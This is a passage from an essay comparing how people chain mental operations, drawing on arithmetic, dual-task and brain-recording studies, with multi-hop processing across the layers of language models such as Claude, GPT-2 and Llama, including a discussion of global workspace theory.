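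Neither side clearly predicts that a reader of the Emily story will work out what she fears before hearing the question. The sentence "Emily is a wolf" makes sense without that inference, and her fear of cats explains nothing else in the story. A minimalist could still allow the inference if both sentences it depends on were fresh in memory. Unlike this reader, BERT receives the question together with the story, so it cannot carry over a result from an earlier reading.

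People may be especially likely to keep facts about categories separate. *On the relation between representations constructed from text comprehension and transitive inference* reports three experiments in which people read texts about sets that contain other sets, recalled the statements, and judged what followed from them. Their recall order and reaction times suggested that they had not merged the statements into a single representation. Earlier research had found that people do merge statements about orderings, such as who is taller than whom. Emily being a wolf is closer to a fact about sets than to an ordering. If the result carries over, a person may keep the two facts about her apart and combine them only when asked, but combine facts about height while reading. In that case, people would have no single procedure for combining facts that a model could be measured against.

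### Doing two operations in a row

Arithmetic tasks show dependent steps more clearly, because the experimenter knows what the intermediate result should be. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, showed people a digit and asked them to add or subtract two, then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five. The comparison should start only after the arithmetic is finished, because it uses the result.

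Across four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene found that processing was only approximately sequential. The comparison seemed to begin before the addition had finished, and at first it used the digit on the screen instead of the result. Suppose the task is to add two to the digit and say whether the result is larger or smaller than five. If the digit is 4, the right response is "larger", since the result is 6, but an early comparison of 4 with five favours "smaller". If the digit is 7, the early comparison favours the right response.

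Lindsey and colleagues' diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows a direct link, from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. In both cases, the original input influences the result without passing through the intermediate answer. But the link from Dallas leads to the right answer and presumably reflects a learned association, while the early comparison in people applies the correct operation to the wrong number.

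Sackur and Dehaene also flashed digits too briefly for people to see them consciously. People could still do each operation on its own better than chance, but they couldn't chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* points out that an unseen digit may instead provide too little evidence for the first operation to finish. In that case, the same chain might exist for seen and unseen digits but stall early for unseen ones.

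#### Traces of the intermediate result

Experimenters can detect traces of people's intermediate results, much as they can detect a bridge entity in a model's hidden state. *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations* found that after adding three numbers, people had trouble telling the sum of the first two from the numbers in the problem. After adding 3 + 4 + 2, for example, they might mistake 7 for one of the numbers they had been given. The intermediate sum was therefore still active after the calculation. Like a successful probe, this shows that the intermediate result is present, but not that the person used it to reach the total.

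In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) tracked adults' fingers as they pointed to the answer to a single addition or subtraction on a number line. The finger first headed for the larger number, then slowly veered towards the correct result, by an amount proportional to the smaller number. The researchers conclude that people process the two numbers one after the other. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 4 and 17, the Jacobian lens showed only the result. That could be a difference in method as much as in arithmetic, since the lens shows only what the model could put into words.

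#### The price of a chain

Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, found that people took longer to do two quick tasks when the second needed the result of the first than when the two were independent. Their times also varied more, and both differences remained after allowing for the usual delay from doing two things in succession. *The Brain's Router*, which simulates such behaviour with a network of artificial neurons, puts the delay from flexible processing at 100 to 500 milliseconds per step.

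Dehaene and Sigman (2012), in *From a single decision to a multi-step algorithm*, explain this by treating each step as a decision. The brain accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, then passes the result to the next step. Each step may involve a great deal of parallel work. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose in *The human Turing machine* that massively parallel computation feeds a slow system that selects one operation after another.

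People seem to do even separate tasks one after the other. In *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, participants responded to a number with one hand and to a tone with the other. When both appeared at once, the two responses came within 150 milliseconds of each other on only 0.8% of trials. But responses mark the end of processing, and the earlier stages may overlap. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (2026) reconstructed the order in which people encoded each of two stimuli, made each central decision and prepared each response. When the stimuli came close together, people used six different orders, and in five of them they began the second task before finishing the first.

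The overlap between these two tasks shows that the order varies from trial to trial, even when the same person is doing the same thing. Finding a different order in different questions put to Llama 3 is therefore not enough on its own to show that the model is unlike us. But because the two tasks didn't depend on each other, the overlap doesn't show that people can begin a second hop without the first.

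### Layers and the timing of brain activity

The studies so far compare people and models only indirectly. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared them on the same text. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the researchers gave the transcript to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and to Llama 2. Seven of the patients had electrodes in the four language areas they examined.

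For each word $w$, the researchers took its hidden state at layer $\ell$, reduced to 50 numbers, and used it to predict the activity $y$ at an electrode some time $\tau$ before or after the word began at $t_w$:

$$\hat{y}(t_w + \tau) = a + b \cdot h_w^{(\ell)}$$

They fitted the weights $a$ and $b$ separately for every electrode, layer and time, from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it in steps of 25 milliseconds. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity on words left out of the fitting. For each layer, they then found the time at which the score, averaged over the electrodes in an area, was highest:

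$$\tau^*(\ell) = \arg\max_\tau\, \text{corr}\big(\hat{y}(t_w + \tau),\, y(t_w + \tau)\big)$$

If deeper layers match later brain activity, $\tau^*$ should rise with $\ell$. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, the correlation between layer number and peak time was 0.85 for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. It was 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe, but the researchers saw no clear order in a third area, close to the early auditory cortex. The widest spread was at the temporal pole, where layer 1 matched best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. Llama 2 gave similar results. (A 2026 correction by Goldstein and colleagues replaced a wrongly drawn figure and left the results unchanged.)

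The match is impressive, but less close than the correlations suggest. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so they tend to peak at similar times, and the 48 layers aren't 48 independent observations. Deeper layers still peaked later in a further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients. The peaks also belong to broad, overlapping curves. All 48 layers predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus around the start of a word, so the brain didn't pass through 48 separate states.

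Goldstein and colleagues considered the simple explanation that early layers still reflect the previous word, late layers reflect the current one, and middle layers blend the two. They built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers were more strongly related to time than the blends were, so the layers' own transformations contribute to that relationship.

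The study also compared the models with the classical levels of linguistics. For every word, the researchers built separate lists of features for its sounds, meaningful parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than the models did, and their peaks showed no significant order in time. That is weak evidence against a classical sequence in the brain, because with four levels even a perfect order would come up by chance once in 24 times. The features for meaning also came from a small neural network trained to recognise named entities, so they weren't purely classical. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of the classical features might do better.

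#### Reading times

Layers have also been compared with how long people take to read. Researchers have long used a language model's surprisal to predict reading times, because people slow down at unexpected words. Reading surprisal from a particular layer $\ell$ gives

$$\text{surprisal}_\ell(w_t) = -\log_2 p^{(\ell)}(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Earlier studies had found that word probabilities from larger language models predicted people's reading times worse than those from smaller models, which seemed to make the larger models less human-like. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues showed that this result came from using only the last layer's probabilities. With probabilities from inner layers, larger models predicted reading times as well as smaller ones or better.

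They also found a rough order. Earlier layers corresponded more closely to a fast measure, how long people's eyes rest on a word. Later layers corresponded more closely to slower measures, such as the brain's response to odd words at around 400 milliseconds and the time people take to choose between two possible next words. These measures come from different tasks, so the order is across kinds of experiment, not stages of a single act of reading. Surprisal is also one number per word, so it can indicate how much effort a word takes, but not whether the effort went into a pronoun, a name or the grammar.

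#### The same order from different operations

In both comparisons, the layers and the human measures change in the same direction. Suppose that a brain and a model each begin with information that is mostly about the current word and gradually add information about its context. The model's first layer will then best match early brain activity, and its last layer will best match late activity. But the brain might add context by working out the grammar and then what the pronouns refer to, while the model does both at once or in the opposite order. The correlation between layer number and time would still be high, because it does not measure which operations took place.

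Linear prediction makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it succeeds whenever the hidden states and the brain activity share some information. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) distinguishes two explanations for accurate prediction, which alone can't show which one is correct. The brain and the model may share mechanisms, or both may merely encode overlapping structure that is present in language itself.

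Goldstein and colleagues themselves question whether each layer handles one class of linguistic features, citing research showing that a layer's function can change with the input and the length of the context. If layer 20 has no fixed sub-task, a match between layer 20 and brain activity at some moment can't show that the brain is performing a particular sub-task then.

Their participants were also only listening to a story. At the temporal pole, the peaks for the model's 48 layers spanned about half a second per word, roughly the time *The Brain's Router* gives for one to five steps of flexible thought. Opus 4.5 produced three successive results of a calculation in the last two-thirds of a single pass. The podcast data don't show how long a person would take to produce those three results, or whether depth would correspond to time in the same way.

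A better test would manipulate one sub-task in both people and models. Researchers could play people versions of the sentences about Horace and his beer that do and don't require an inference, and see when brain activity begins to differ. They could then check at which of a model's layers the link between "beer" and "picnic supplies" becomes readable, and whether breaking that link changes the model's answer to a question about the picnic. If sentences that delay the link in people also make it appear in deeper layers, that would be evidence about coreference in particular.

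### Depth in place of time

Gurnee and colleagues used a theory of human consciousness to interpret the word-like representations they found in Claude. Two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), assessed the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They wrote at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic published their commentary alongside others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their exchanges with the company also led to new experiments, so the commentary is partly a contribution to the work it assesses.

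According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a global workspace, which makes it available to all of them. A person can then report it, hold it in mind or use it in a new task. The theory is relevant to question answering because passing the result of one operation to another is the kind of flexible use thought to need the workspace.

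Dehaene and Naccache see several parallels in Claude. The J-space, the set of representations that the Jacobian lens picks out, accounts for under 10% of the variance in any layer. Many parts of the network write to it and read from it. It carries intermediate results in reasoning, but routine work doesn't depend on it. For example, models track the number of characters in a line to help predict when the line will end, but this count enters the J-space only if a task explicitly requires it.

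In Sackur and Dehaene's experiment, people could perform single operations on digits they hadn't consciously seen but couldn't chain them. Claude's results are partly similar. Without its most active J-space representations, it could still answer SQuAD questions but failed two-hop ones. However, it also did much worse on trivia questions, many of which presumably need only one fact, whereas people could still perform single operations.

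#### No loop within a pass

The brain sustains a conscious state through loops, in which activity returns to the regions it came from, but a transformer has no loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but suggest it may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. The layers carry out serial computations, for instance in mental arithmetic, so depth could stand in for the way human thought unfolds over time. And when a model writes, each new token becomes input for the next pass, which creates a loop across tokens.

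Depth is an imperfect substitute for recurrence, as the failures on two-hop questions show. A loop lets the same circuits act on each new result, whereas an ordinary transformer may have to store a fact twice to use it in a second hop. A person who knows the capital of Texas presumably doesn't need a second copy of that fact to use it after working out that Dallas is in Texas. Dehaene and Naccache cite work that treats successive layers as equivalent to a recurrent network, but the equivalence is most convincing when the layers share weights. Looped transformers share weights in this way, which makes them more like a brain than BERT is in this respect.

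People can spend longer on a harder question. A transformer with a fixed number of layers runs every token through all of them, so it can do more processing only by using more tokens, whether written reasoning or filler.

#### Capacity and all-or-none entry

Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the J-space can hold about 25 active concepts at once. Most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items, and according to the theory, people can attend to only one representation at a time. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the figure for Claude is too high, because several of the words may describe one object or scene. A later analysis supports them, having found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all. These ideas changed abruptly when the topic did.

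A limited capacity should also make two tasks interfere with each other. Claude did moderately worse at arithmetic when it had to keep an unrelated concept in mind. When people do two tasks at once, one is usually delayed. A model's pass through its layers is fixed, so neither task can be delayed and interference could only appear as errors. Those errors would be hard to compare with human delays even if the underlying limit were the same.

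The theory also predicts that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. When a faint image crosses the threshold of awareness, brain activity jumps after about 250 milliseconds to a strong, widespread state. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that nobody had shown such a jump in Claude, and they proposed looking for one by presenting images at graded strengths. Gurnee and colleagues then added their experiment with blended country names, in which the later layers settled on one country. The commentary describes this result as a sign of limited capacity, but leaves open whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

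The commentary also mentions a preliminary experiment on a problem similar to joining distant facts. The first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", and the number of irrelevant words between them varied. Deleting J-space representations impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. In people and other animals, learning to link two events across a gap of a second or two seems to require awareness, while linking overlapping events doesn't. The parallel is suggestive, but a gap in the text isn't a gap in time for a transformer, because its attention can reach a distant token as directly as the previous one.

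Much of the human evidence on chaining comes from Dehaene and his collaborators, who interpret it through the same workspace theory. A psychologist who doubted that chaining needs a workspace could accept every result from Claude and still see no special similarity between Claude and people.

### What "human-like" can mean

People don't finish each sub-task before starting the next, as CoreNLP does, so a human-like model need not either. People use the objects they see on a table to interpret a sentence's grammar, and they start comparing numbers before they have finished adding. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a network that partly works through Texas and partly associates Dallas directly with Austin could be more human-like than one that always goes through Texas.

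This makes the claim that models work like people easy to satisfy unless we specify which features of human processing they should share. Errors are useful evidence because they depend on how a system reaches its answers. If Claude compared numbers as Sackur and Dehaene's participants did, its J-space should briefly favour "smaller" for the digit 4 before the sum becomes available, and it should make more mistakes for 4 than for 7. If Claude treated the given part of a sentence as Hornby's participants did, it should miss false assumptions in a question more often than false assertions. Both predictions could fail even in a model that performs every sub-task correctly and in a sensible order.
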